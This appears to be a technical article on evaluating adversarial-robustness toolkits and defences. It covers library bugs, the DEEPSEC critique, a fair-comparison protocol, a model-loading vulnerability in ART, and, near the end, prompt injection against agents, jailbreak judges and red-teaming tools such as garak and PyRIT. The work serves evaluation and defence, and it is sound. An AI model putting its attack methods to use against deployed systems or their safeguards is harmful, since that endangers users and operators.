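Restarts explain the ℓ1 results less well, since ART's version also did very badly on the undefended network. The two versions may not be the same algorithm. AttackBench's tables list the original as APGD-ℓ1, a version of APGD that its inventors redesigned for this norm in 2021, and ART's as plain APGD. Cinà and colleagues explain that a standard ℓ1 step changes only one value at a time, which works poorly when every pixel also has to stay within its valid range. APGD-ℓ1 changes many values at once. Part of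 the gap may come from this redesign rather than from the restarts. Running ART's version again with one start would show how much each contributes.

### APGD on ImageNet

On ImageNet, AdvLib's APGD did much better than the original, by Cinà and colleagues' account:

| Norm | AdvLib | Original | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 95.9% | 36.2% | 59.7 points |
| ℓ∞ | 97.0% | 39.1% | 57.9 points |

AdvLib uses DLR loss by default, while the original uses cross-entropy. The choice of loss can matter this much, as the tests of distillation showed, but it probably isn't the whole explanation here. With the same defaults, the two versions were within about two points of each other on average under both norms on CIFAR-10, and the original was slightly ahead. The Foolbox version of BIM, an attack that repeats FGSM and normally uses cross-entropy, also scored 97.3% and 98% on ImageNet.

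The ℓ2 gap is also uncertain because the researchers' table of top results lists the original and AdvLib versions together as giving similar results, which contradicts the 36.2% in their text. The ℓ∞ table lists only AdvLib's version, so that gap seems more reliable. To test whether the loss causes the gaps, someone would need to run each version with both losses.

### Extra passes per step

Some versions of Carlini–Wagner and FAB compute the gradients of two logits separately and then subtract one from the other. Subtracting the logits first gives the same gradient with one backward pass instead of two. If both versions are limited to the same number of passes, the slower one completes fewer steps.

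Judging by its pass counts, ART's Carlini–Wagner attack seems to work the slower way. On the undefended network under ℓ2, it used 475 forward and 1,524 backward passes and scored 84.8%, while AdvLib's version used 999 of each and scored 96.0%. If both attacks run for the same number of steps, the difference in scores should be smaller, but ART's will take longer.

### A stronger sign of a fault

The discrepancy in Foolbox's version of FMN, the fast minimum-norm attack, is harder to justify. Under ℓ1 and ℓ∞, the Foolbox version matched the original code on all five CIFAR-10 models. Under ℓ2, its optimality averaged about 54%, compared with 89% for the original.

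FMN looks for the smallest change by itself, so AttackBench's search over ε can't have caused the difference. The limit on passes doesn't explain it either. On the undefended network, Foolbox's version used 938 passes of each kind and scored 66.2%, while the original used 1,000 and scored 97.6%. The good results under two norms make a wrapper error unlikely. The remaining explanations are a different default setting for ℓ2 or a mistake in that part of the code, so it is worth comparing the two versions before relying on Foolbox's.

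### Crashes and runs that did nothing

Cinà and colleagues say that they found five programming errors, but they describe only three crashes:

- The original code for the Brendel & Bethge attack, which starts from images that the model gets wrong, crashes if any starting image is still classified correctly.
- DeepFool in Torchattacks crashes on a batch if an image's label equals the number of classes.
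- FMN in Foolbox crashes under ℓ0 when it projects the change back into the permitted range.

When Torchattacks' APGD received images in batches, it stopped after one forward pass and no backward passes. It did not crash, so a tester could easily miss the problem. The attack succeeded on 5.2% of images against the undefended network, probably because the network already misclassified them. Given one image at a time, it used about 800 forward and 800 backward passes and had an optimality of 98.5%, among the best results under ℓ∞.

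The batch run computed no gradients, so its optimality should have been about 0%, but Cinà and colleagues list it at 66%. FAB on k-Winners-Take-All shows a similar anomaly under ℓ2. Torchattacks' version fooled the model on 34.6% of images and had an optimality of 50%, while the original fooled it on 93.6% and had an optimality of 1.4%. Neither 66% nor 50% fits the published formula if the attacks changed nothing, so optimality scores for attacks with low success rates are unreliable.

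High success rates can also mislead. Foolbox's DeepFool eventually fooled k-Winners-Take-All on every image under ℓ2, but its optimality was 0.9% because the changes it needed were far larger than the reference.

On the project's website, Cinà, Rony, Pintor and their co-authors warn that faulty attack code may have inflated published robustness results. Checking an old result requires knowing exactly which code produced it, and the library's name may not be enough to identify that code. For example, SecML-Torch's PGD function can run different implementations and uses Foolbox's by default, according to the library's *Source code for secmlt.adv.evasion.pgd*. Only SecML-Torch's own implementation supports trackers, which record measurements during the attack, so a user who wants to use trackers to look for discarded successes has to select that implementation explicitly.

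## Why defence scores from different toolkits are hard to compare

When two papers report different robust accuracies for two defences, most of the gap may come from differences in the networks, test images, budgets, attacks or software used. Any of these can shift a score by more than the few points that often separate competing defences. In a 2025 summary, Cinà and colleagues list three recurring problems: researchers test on different models and with different metrics, library developers rewrite attacks without checking them against the original code, and some attacks get more computation than others through restarts or extra tuning.

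### Where a difference can come from

| What differs | Example | How to correct it |
|---|---|---|
| The defence | One tester leaves out a component | New run |
| Its re-implementation or training | Fewer epochs or a different loss | New run, with the original weights if possible |
| The base model | A larger network | Train both defences on the same network |
| The test images | 1,000 images or all 10,000 | Recalculate from results for each image |
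| The threat model | ε of 4/255 or 8/255 | Sometimes recalculate, otherwise new run |
| The attack and its settings | 10 steps or 100 | New run |
| The software version | Before or after a bug fix | New run, unless the fix cannot affect the attack |

Different versions of a defence can share a name. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, recounts that after he broke the Sabre defence, its developers proposed a new component to prevent the attack. Anyone reporting a score for Sabre therefore needs to state whether the tested version included that component.

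Training details also affect scores, as learning-rate schedules did in BackdoorBench. On RobustBench, a larger network alone added more than three percentage points of robust accuracy for one training method.

### What can be corrected without a new run

Some differences in how papers report results can be corrected with arithmetic alone. Suppose a model has 85% clean accuracy, and a paper reports a 40% attack success rate, counted over the images the model classified correctly before the attack. Robust accuracy is then 60% of 85%, or 51%, which readers can compare with a robust accuracy from another paper.

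Saved results from a minimum-norm attack give robust accuracy at any ε in that norm. A fixed-budget attack gives less information. A score of 50% at 4/255 means robust accuracy at 8/255 is at most 50%, because any change that works at 4/255 also fits within 8/255. A score at 8/255 sets no such limit at 4/255, because the successful changes may all need the larger budget.

Readers can also measure the ℓ2 size of saved ℓ∞ examples and count those that fit an ℓ2 budget. But the attack wasn't designed to keep the ℓ2 size small, so the count will probably miss many errors.

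Results for each image let readers compare two defences on the images that both testers used, but there may be few of these. Two random samples of 1,000 from a test set of 10,000 share only about 100 images, so each defence's score on the shared images has a standard error of about five percentage points.

Recalculating a score from saved results can't correct for a weak attack. If ten steps of PGD failed on an image, those results don't show whether 100 steps would have succeeded.

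### The DEEPSEC platform

Ling, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *DEEPSEC*, tried to compare defences fairly by putting everything into one PyTorch platform. Their project page, *A Uniform Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models*, lists 16 attacks, half of them targeted, and 13 defences. The tests had four steps:

1. Train an undefended network on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and choose clean images at random.
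2. Run each attack on that network and save the altered images.
3. Build a defended version of the network with each defence.
4. Test whether the saved images fool the defended versions.

In a paper at IEEE S&P, a leading security conference, Ling and colleagues concluded that all the defences were "more or less effective" against existing attacks and that the detectors spotted adversarial examples about equally well.

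The most detailed criticism is *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning* (Carlini, May 2019). Carlini's main objection is that Ling and colleagues never ran their attacks on the defended networks. Replaying saved images tests only whether an attack on one network transfers to another. They called their tests white-box, but an attacker with white-box access to a defended network would attack it directly.

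Carlini had already raised this objection on DEEPSEC's GitHub page, in *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner* (2019). He compared the tests to inventing a computer that stores its bytes in an unusual order. All existing malware would fail on it, but the computer would be no more secure, because attackers could rewrite the malware for the new order.

### Faults in DEEPSEC's attacks

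DEEPSEC's attacks also had lower success rates than other versions of the same attacks:

| Attack | DEEPSEC | Comparison | Source of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.3 | 30.4% | 66% | Carlini's version, on DEEPSEC's MNIST network |
| JSMA, γ = 0.1 | 76% | 95% | CleverHans |
| BIM, ε = 0.3 | 75.6% | 100% | earlier research |
| PGD, ε = 0.3 | 82.4% | 100% | earlier research |

The JSMA attack changes only a few pixels, and γ limits the share it may change. The FGSM comparison is the most convincing because both versions attacked the same network. The 100% figures come from other researchers' networks, so differences between the networks could explain part of those gaps.

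In an unfinished draft, Carlini compared the FGSM attacks in two libraries, CleverHans and DEEPSEC. CleverHans supported only TensorFlow at the time, so he copied the weights of DEEPSEC's PyTorch network into a TensorFlow model and checked that both gave the same predictions, with the same confidence, on every training and test image. CleverHans's FGSM made the copy misclassify 61% of images. The original PyTorch network also misclassified 61% when he gave it the saved adversarial images, so the change of framework can't explain why DEEPSEC's own FGSM did so much worse.

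Chance can't explain the gap either. Carlini ran DEEPSEC's FGSM code 16 times and got an average success rate of 32.7%, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. His own version succeeded 66% of the time, which is almost five standard deviations higher.

That spread also casts doubt on comparisons between DEEPSEC's attacks, which Ling and colleagues reported without error bars. If two attacks both vary this much and the tester runs each once, a gap of up to about 19 points could easily be chance. The spread is odd, because standard FGSM has no random step, and drawing a new sample of 1,000 images for every run would produce a standard deviation of only about 1.5 points.

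### A defence that lost strength in the copying

DEEPSEC's version of Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training added clean images to the adversarial ones, used a smaller network and ran for 20 epochs instead of 83. In DEEPSEC's results, it did worse than an older, weaker form of adversarial training, which contradicted earlier research.

Carlini suggests the three changes may have caused this reversal. He didn't retrain the network to test each one, so it is unclear how much each mattered. He did show that DEEPSEC's score is for a different defence from the one Mądry and colleagues published.

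### Mismatched counts and budgets

DEEPSEC tested the defences only on altered images that had already fooled the undefended network. This distorted its comparison of two attacks that push an image towards the label the model considers least likely. LLC does this in one step, while ILLC takes many. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10, where the defended network is the adversarially trained one:

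| Attack | Images that fooled the undefended network | Of those, images that fooled the defended network | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLC | 134 of 1,000 | about 52 | 39% |
| ILLC | 1,000 of 1,000 | 163 | 16.3% |

LLC looks more than twice as effective as ILLC, although ILLC fooled the defended network on three times as many images. Readers can't correct LLC's success rate, because DEEPSEC never tested the defended network on the other 866 images.

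The budgets also caused problems. DEEPSEC used ℓ∞ budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 on CIFAR-10, about three and six times the usual size. It also tested the adversarially trained network against ℓ0 and ℓ1 attacks, although Mądry and colleagues had claimed robustness only to ℓ∞ changes below 0.031.

In one set of MNIST results, attacks did worse with a perturbation budget of 0.6 than with 0.2, a clear sign of a weak attack. Carlini's draft attributes this to FGSM, which takes a single step of the full size even when a smaller one would work better.

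The draft also criticises how DEEPSEC compared detectors. Ling and colleagues adjusted detection thresholds separately for each attack, but a real defender doesn't know which attack is coming. False-positive rates still ranged from 1.5% to 9.0%, so similar detection rates don't show that two detectors are equally good.

### The reply and what happened afterwards

DEEPSEC's maintainer replied on GitHub that the paper states at the start its assumption that the attacker knows the original model but doesn't know about any defence. He argued that adaptive attacks depend on the attacker's skill, and that nobody can prove a given attack is the best. He added that users could run DEEPSEC's attacks on most defended networks by replacing the model file.

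In March 2019, Carlini replied that the paper should state this limit in the abstract and beside every general conclusion. A speaker at another security conference had already cited the paper as evidence that existing defences work against white-box attacks.

In his published critique, Carlini advises readers to disregard DEEPSEC's main defence results except as evidence about transfer. This seems right, because replaying images generated against another model is not a white-box test, even if the code is correct. Carlini examined only four of the 16 attacks and one of the 13 defences and found a serious flaw in each, so the quality of the remaining code is unknown.

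According to Ecosyste.ms, DEEPSEC's code was last changed on 21 May 2019, four days after the critique, and the project had 15 open issues as of August 2024. In January 2026, the project page still offered "Version 0.0" and had no correction notice.

### Averages hide the most effective attack

DEEPSEC also ranked defences by their average accuracy across attacks. The invented figures below show the problem:

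| Defence | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Attack 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 80% | 80% | 80% | 10% | 62.5% |
| D | 55% | 55% | 50% | 50% | 52.5% |

C has the better average, but an attacker who can choose would use attack 4, which leaves C with 10% accuracy. Adding two more weak attacks that each leave C with 80% accuracy would raise its average to 68.3% without making C more secure.

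DEEPSEC also averaged results across attacks that used different norms. By Carlini's count, ℓ∞ attacks made up 50% of the average, ℓ2 attacks 45% and ℓ0 attacks 5%. A defence with 90% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, 30% under ℓ2 and 10% under ℓ0 would average 59%, which is far from its accuracy under any of the three norms.

An average score across attacks would be useful if its weights matched how often real attackers use each method. But DEEPSEC's weights probably just reflect how many attacks of each kind the platform included.

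### Why one toolkit does not make a comparison fair

Running every defence through the same attack code removes one source of error, but a defence that masks its gradients can still score higher than one that doesn't, even if it is no more robust.

Bugs also affect some defences more than others. A toolkit whose PGD attack discards successful adversarial images would favour k-Winners-Take-All, whose measured accuracy rose by 23 points because of that fault in tests by Pintor and colleagues.

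Identical training settings can be unfair too. Training every defence for 20 epochs, for example, puts one that needs 83 at a disadvantage.

### An invented cross-test

Suppose one paper reports 58% robust accuracy for defence A in toolkit X, and another reports 52% for defence B in toolkit Y. A seems better by six points. Somebody then tests each defence in the other toolkit as well. All the figures are made up:

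| Defence | Toolkit X | Toolkit Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 58% | 47% |
| B | 61% | 52% |

B scores higher than A in both toolkits, by three points in X and five in Y. A seemed better only because its developers used X, which has the weaker attacks. A scores 11 points lower in Y than in X, so comparing A's score in X with B's score in Y gives A a six-point lead.

The cross-test still doesn't prove that B is more robust, because an attacker could use both toolkits. If the testers used the same 1,000 images throughout and both models have 85% clean accuracy, the table alone shows only that between 20% and 47% of images survive both toolkits for A, and between 28% and 52% for B.

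If X and Y break mostly the same images on A, 46% might survive both. If they break different images on B, only 40% might survive. A would then be ahead after all, so the testers need each image's result as well as the four percentages.

### A protocol for a fair comparison

1. Get the original weights and the complete defence from each developer, and check that clean accuracy matches the published figure. If retraining is unavoidable, first reproduce the developer's score under the developer's own attack.
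2. Choose one threat model that both developers claim to resist, including the norm, ε, pixel scale and what the attacker knows.
3. Choose the test images before attacking, and use the same ones for both defences.
4. Run the same standard attacks directly on both defences, and count an image as broken if any attack succeeds.
5. Design an adaptive attack for each defence, then try it on the other one too if it can run there.
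6. Put equal effort into both. Allow the same number of passes per image, and record how long people spent on each attack and how many settings they tried.
7. Report the uncertainty in each score and in the gap between them.
8. Release the altered images, along with the attack code.

Testing the developers' original weights shows which finished model is more robust. It doesn't show which training method is better if one developer used a larger network or more data. To compare the methods, testers have to train both defences on the same network, several times each. A single run can be badly misleading, as shown by the TRADES networks that differed only in their random seed.

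Testing both defences on the same images makes small differences easier to detect. In the example, B leads by three points in toolkit X. If the testers had used a separate sample of 1,000 images for each defence, the standard error of that gap would be about 2.2 points, and the lead could easily be chance. With shared images, the gap depends only on the images where the two defences get different results. Suppose the attack defeats only A on 90 images and only B on 60. The gap is still 30 images, or three points, but its standard error is about 1.2 points, so chance is a much less likely explanation.

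If testers release their adversarial images, other people can check the result without trusting the attack code. They only need to confirm that each image stays within ε and that the model misclassifies it. Testers should save the exact decimal values, which take about 123 megabytes for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, because rounding to 8 bits can undo a very small change. If the defence is randomised, the checker has to run it several times on each image. Images made to attack defence A are evidence only about A, and treating them as a full test of defence B would repeat DEEPSEC's mistake.

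### Standard or adaptive attacks

The DEEPSEC maintainer's objection to adaptive attacks has some merit. If experts spend a month attacking one defence and reduce its accuracy to 30%, while somebody else spends an afternoon on another and reduces it to 45%, the scores may reflect the attackers' effort more than the strength of the defences. A fixed set of attacks takes less work, and other people can repeat it exactly.

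A defence can score well against a fixed set of attacks yet remain vulnerable to other adversarial examples, because its developer can adjust it until the known attacks fail, even without meaning to cheat. For example, thermometer encoding with adversarial training looked far more robust than the model by Mądry and colleagues, but proved less robust once Athalye and colleagues adapted their attack to it.

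The choice also depends on the purpose of the test. Carlini and colleagues cite defending against a real adversary as one common reason for measuring robustness, and such an adversary has no reason to stick to a standard list of attacks.

The maintainer is right that nobody can prove an adaptive attack is the best possible, but the same is true of a fixed one. Unequal skill or effort in finding attacks makes a ranking doubtful, but every successful attack within the threat model still reveals a real error. DEEPSEC could also have run its standard attacks, unchanged, on each defended network. That would have been as standardised as replaying saved images and much closer to the white-box test its developers described.

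Standard attacks are good enough to rank the kinds of models on which they have proved reliable, such as ordinary adversarially trained networks. RobustBench restricts its entries for this reason. For other defences, testers should publish each score under standard attacks alongside the score under adaptive attacks. If serious efforts to adapt the attacks to both defences in a comparison hardly change either score, the ranking is fairly credible. If adapting the attacks halves one score, more work might lower it again, so testers should keep attacking that defence before they rank it.

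## Maintenance, security flaws and use on current models

A tester needs attack code that still works to repeat an old robustness test or to run the same attacks on two defences. PyTorch, TensorFlow and Python all change, so the toolkits that depend on them need ongoing updates. In August 2026, Owotogbe and colleagues reported how many of these toolkits still receive updates.

### How the study chose and classified its tools

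The researchers started with 11 tools from an earlier comparison, including ART, Foolbox and CleverHans. They then searched GitHub for 43 terms taken from these projects' descriptions and package names. They found 334 new candidates and rejected 317 of them, including course assignments and code that only reproduced a single paper. The remaining 17 brought the total to 28.

The study covered only Python projects and kept at most ten results from each search. It also ranked repositories by stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to find again, so it may have missed new or little-known tools.

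A project counted as active if somebody had made a commit (a saved change to the code) on its main branch in the 180 days before 21 January 2026. It counted as archived if its owner had made it read-only, and as inactive otherwise. Five tools were active, 22 were inactive and one was archived. The table shows some of the tools from earlier sections:

| Tool | Status | Last commit | Stars | Contributors |
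|---|---|---|---|---|
| ART | active | 2025 | 5,784 | 109 |
| SecML-Torch | active | 2025 | 102 | 10 |
| Foolbox | inactive | 2024 | 2,936 | 32 |
| CleverHans | inactive | 2023 | 6,402 | 108 |
| Torchattacks | inactive | 2023 | 2,135 | 16 |
| AutoAttack | inactive | 2023 | 733 | 15 |

The other active tools were ASTRA-RL; LLMart, a toolkit for language models; and SecML-Malware, which tests Windows malware detectors. The archived tool was PromptBench, Microsoft's library for evaluating language models, which gained 1,386 stars in 2023.

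A tool's GitHub star count is a poor guide to whether it is still maintained. CleverHans had the most stars of any tool in the study, and 221 people starred it in 2025, two years after its last commit.

Six of the inactive tools, including TextAttack and DeepRobust, had commits in 2025, so a limit of one year instead of 180 days could have raised the number of active tools from five to as many as 11.

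Active projects can be slow to deal with problems. ART took an average of 173 days to close a user-reported issue, compared with 149 for Foolbox, 80 for CleverHans and 42 for SecML-Torch.

### How long tools stay active

Five of the projects were still active, so their full lifespans were unknown. Leaving them out would make tools look shorter-lived than they are. The researchers used the Kaplan–Meier method, which counts each active project as having lasted at least to its current age.

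Suppose three tools become inactive after one, three and five years, while a fourth is two years old and still active. Three of the four stay active past the first year. The two-year-old tool then drops out of the calculation because its future is unknown, and one of the remaining two stays active past the third year. The estimated share that stays active for more than three years is 3/4 × 1/2, or 37.5%.

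For the 27 tools that were not archived, the median time from first commit to inactivity was 40.63 months. An estimated 92.44% were still active after one year and 30.42% after five. A project counted as inactive after 180 days without a commit, and these figures include those 180 days.

The paper also reports a second set of results, with a median of 34.7 months and 25.5% still active after five years. The two medians differ by almost exactly 180 days, so the second set probably counts each project as ended at its last commit. In both sets, the estimates for older projects are rough because so few tools have reached that age.

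### Using an inactive tool

An inactive tool may still work. The formula for FGSM hasn't changed since 2014, so correct code for it needs updating only when the software it depends on changes. Stability can also be an advantage. RobustBench scores models with AutoAttack, so changing the attack could make new scores incomparable with old ones.

Faults in CleverHans may be going unfixed. Owotogbe and colleagues cite version 4.0.0, the same version in which Pintor and colleagues found that PGD discarded successful adversarial examples.

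Changes in deep-learning frameworks can also make old results hard to repeat. ART 1.20.0 dropped support for TensorFlow 1 and MXNet, along with the attacks that existed only for those frameworks, as the release notes on NewReleases show. Someone who tested a TensorFlow 1 model with ART 1.19 therefore can't repeat the test by installing the latest version. There are two ways round this:

- **Recreate the old setup**, with the original versions of ART, TensorFlow and Python. This is the best way to check a published number, but it also brings back any bugs in the old code.
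- **Copy the model's weights into a newer framework**, then check that both versions make the same predictions, as Carlini did with DEEPSEC's network. The tester can then use current attacks, but a different score may come from the new attack code.

### ART's latest release

As of June 2026, the latest version of ART, the toolkit that IBM Research started, was 1.20.1, released on 7 July 2025. The package had about 27,700 downloads in 30 days, though some of these came from automated systems. Over the previous quarter, 37% of downloads were of older versions, so two people who report using ART may have run different code.

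Development seems to have slowed. Owotogbe and colleagues count 296 code changes that were proposed in 2021 and have since been closed, compared with 60 for 2024. OpenTrain, a site that tracks the code behind research papers, listed ART's most recent update as 12 December 2025 when it checked about 180 days later. Unless somebody has added code since then, ART would now also be inactive under the study's rule.

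### The flaw in ART's Kubeflow component

Kubeflow runs machine-learning work as a series of automated steps, often on a cluster of computers. ART includes a component that runs a robustness test as one of these steps. NVD's *CVE-2026-31229 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a security flaw in how this component loads models. The flaw affects versions up to and including 1.20.1.

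The component opens PyTorch model files without the `weights_only=True` setting, which restricts what a file may contain. Without it, a file can also include Python objects that can run code when loaded, so a malicious model file could run an attacker's code on the computer performing the test.

The flaw puts people at risk if they run the Kubeflow component and either load models from storage that an untrusted person can change or let such a person choose which model to load. The NVD entry doesn't report the flaw in ART's attacks, defences or estimators. An ordinary script that uses ART to attack the user's own model doesn't use the affected component.

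The latest release, 1.20.1, is also affected, so updating doesn't help. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-31229 adversarial-robustness-toolbox* (2026) listed no fixed version when it was last updated on 8 July 2026, and vuln.today's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox CVE-2026-31229* (2026) also lists no patch. Until there is a fix, the safest choice is to run the tests without this component. Teams that need it can reduce the risk by loading only models from sources they trust and keeping passwords and private data out of the test environment.

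Debian lists two other reported flaws in the same component, *CVE-2026-31228* and *CVE-2026-31230*. Both concern settings that the component treats as Python code instead of plain values. Anyone who uses the component should therefore also control who can edit the test's settings.

### What changes when the model handles text

Testing a language model, like testing an image classifier, requires stating a threat model, measuring ordinary performance and adapting the attacks to the defence. But most of the mathematics in the older toolkits assumes that inputs are numbers that an attacker can change by small amounts.

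Text is discrete, so an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount the way they can make a pixel 0.007 brighter. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. With a list of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible passages of 20 tokens, and a gradient step from one token will usually land between tokens instead of on another one.

There is also no obvious equivalent of ε for text. "The payment was approved" and "The payment was not approved" differ by one word but have opposite meanings, while two sentences with no words in common can mean the same thing. In many tests of chatbots, the attacker can write anything, so there is no original input to stay close to.

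TextAttack and OpenAttack handle the simpler case of text classifiers, such as spam filters. The tester can still compare the predicted label with the correct one, but also has to check that the altered text kept its meaning.

### Deciding whether an attack succeeded

A chatbot's answer has no correct label to compare it with, so a person, a set of rules or another model has to judge whether the answer broke the developer's policy, and that judgment can be wrong.

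Suppose a judge recognises 90% of harmful replies but also flags 5% of harmless ones. The table shows what it would report for 1,000 replies before and after the developer adds a defence:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 100 | 20 |
| Harmful replies that the judge flags | 90 | 18 |
| Harmless replies that the judge flags | 45 | 49 |
| True attack success rate | 10% | 2% |
| Measured attack success rate | 13.5% | 6.7% |

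The defence prevents 80% of the harmful replies, but the measured rate falls by only about half. Two tools with different judges could therefore report different success rates for the same replies. A tester should have people check a sample of the judge's decisions, including replies it labelled harmless.

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so repeating a request raises the chance of getting a harmful reply. Repeated attempts also help attackers against randomised image defences. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts per request.

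### Testing through an interface

Many developers offer their language models only through an online interface, so outside testers can't see gradients and often can't see probabilities. Their tests resemble black-box tests of image classifiers, but the target may be a whole system with hidden instructions and filters. Such a test is useful for assessing the product, but it can't show whether the model or a filter stopped an attack.

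The developer can also change the system without changing its name, so a test report should include the date and the most specific model version available. Saved replies let others check the judge's decisions later, even if they can't repeat the test.

Some models accept pictures as well as text. Pixels are still numbers, so gradient attacks can work on the image input if the tester has access to the model's parameters. One of the 28 tools, RobustVLM, is designed for these models.

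### Tests of agents

An agent is a model that can take actions, such as reading email or using other software. Someone other than the user may attack it. In prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page, hoping the agent will follow them.

Talluri describes AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks and 629 tests of prompt injection. GPT-4o's task-completion score fell from 69% without attacks to 45% under attack. This score measures usefulness rather than attack success, since an agent can fail its task without obeying the attacker. A test should report both usefulness and attack success rate, because an agent that refuses every task would be safe but useless. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its scores are a poor guide to how current agents would do.

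Agents can also carry out attacks for the tester. According to Talluri, a 2025 benchmark by Carlini and colleagues found that an agent succeeded on 75% of simplified exercises in breaking defences but on only 13% of tasks that used real defence code. A stronger language model scored 54% on the exercises and 21% on the real code. Models have improved a great deal since then, so agents may now be more useful for designing adaptive attacks, but those results are a reason to check their work on real code.

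### garak, PyRIT and HarmBench

These tools are for red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave in order to find its weaknesses. Talluri summarises what each one does:

| Tool | What it does | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| garak | scans a language model for weaknesses, using about 100 kinds of attack | a first check for known problems |
| PyRIT | automates red teaming over several turns of conversation | testing whether a model's behaviour changes as a conversation goes on |
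| HarmBench | standardises red teaming, with 18 attack methods and 33 target models | comparing models or attacks under the same conditions |

Of the three, HarmBench is the most similar to RobustBench, because it gives researchers a common test. A good result from any of the three applies only to the attacks and judge that the tester used.

Owotogbe and colleagues studied none of the three, perhaps because the search terms came from older toolkits. Their finding that most tools are inactive therefore can't be applied to these three without checking.

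The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) has little to offer for chatbots. Its index covers images, tables, audio and video but lists no module for language models. The 1.17.0 release notes from IBM Research's original project mention an estimator for Hugging Face classification models but don't specify whether it handles text. Even if it does, a classification estimator works with a fixed set of classes and can't evaluate a written answer.

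### Choosing a toolkit

The first requirement for a library is that it has the attacks the task needs, since a well-maintained library is no use without them. The second is that it works with the model's framework. Users can then choose between libraries that meet both requirements by how well they are maintained.

| Task | Tool | Works with | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several kinds of threat, or models that aren't neural networks | ART | PyTorch, TensorFlow 2, scikit-learn and others | active |
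| Finding the smallest successful change | Foolbox | PyTorch, TensorFlow, JAX | inactive |
| Quick attacks on an image classifier | Torchattacks | PyTorch | inactive |
| A standard score for an adversarially trained classifier | AutoAttack | mainly PyTorch | inactive |
| Recording what happens during an attack | SecML-Torch | PyTorch | active |
| Attacks on a text classifier | TextAttack | text models | inactive |
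| Red teaming a chatbot | garak or PyRIT | language models | not in the study |

For a new project that tests only PyTorch image classifiers, AutoAttack is a good place to start, and SecML-Torch can help investigate attacks that fail. ART is a better fit for a team that also needs to test poisoning or privacy, because using one library is easier than combining several. CleverHans is still useful for its short, readable attack code, but its inactivity makes it riskier for a system that has to run for years.

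Before relying on any of these tools, a tester should install it in a clean environment and attack a public model with a published score. If the result is close to that score, the tool probably still works for that kind of test. This check takes little time and is better evidence than the date of the last commit.

Besides the toolkit's version and settings, Owotogbe and colleagues recommend recording the framework version, the date of the test, whether the project was still active and how the tester determined this. An organisation that depends on a toolkit for regular tests should save a working copy of the whole environment and decide who will repair or replace the tool if its developers stop maintaining it.
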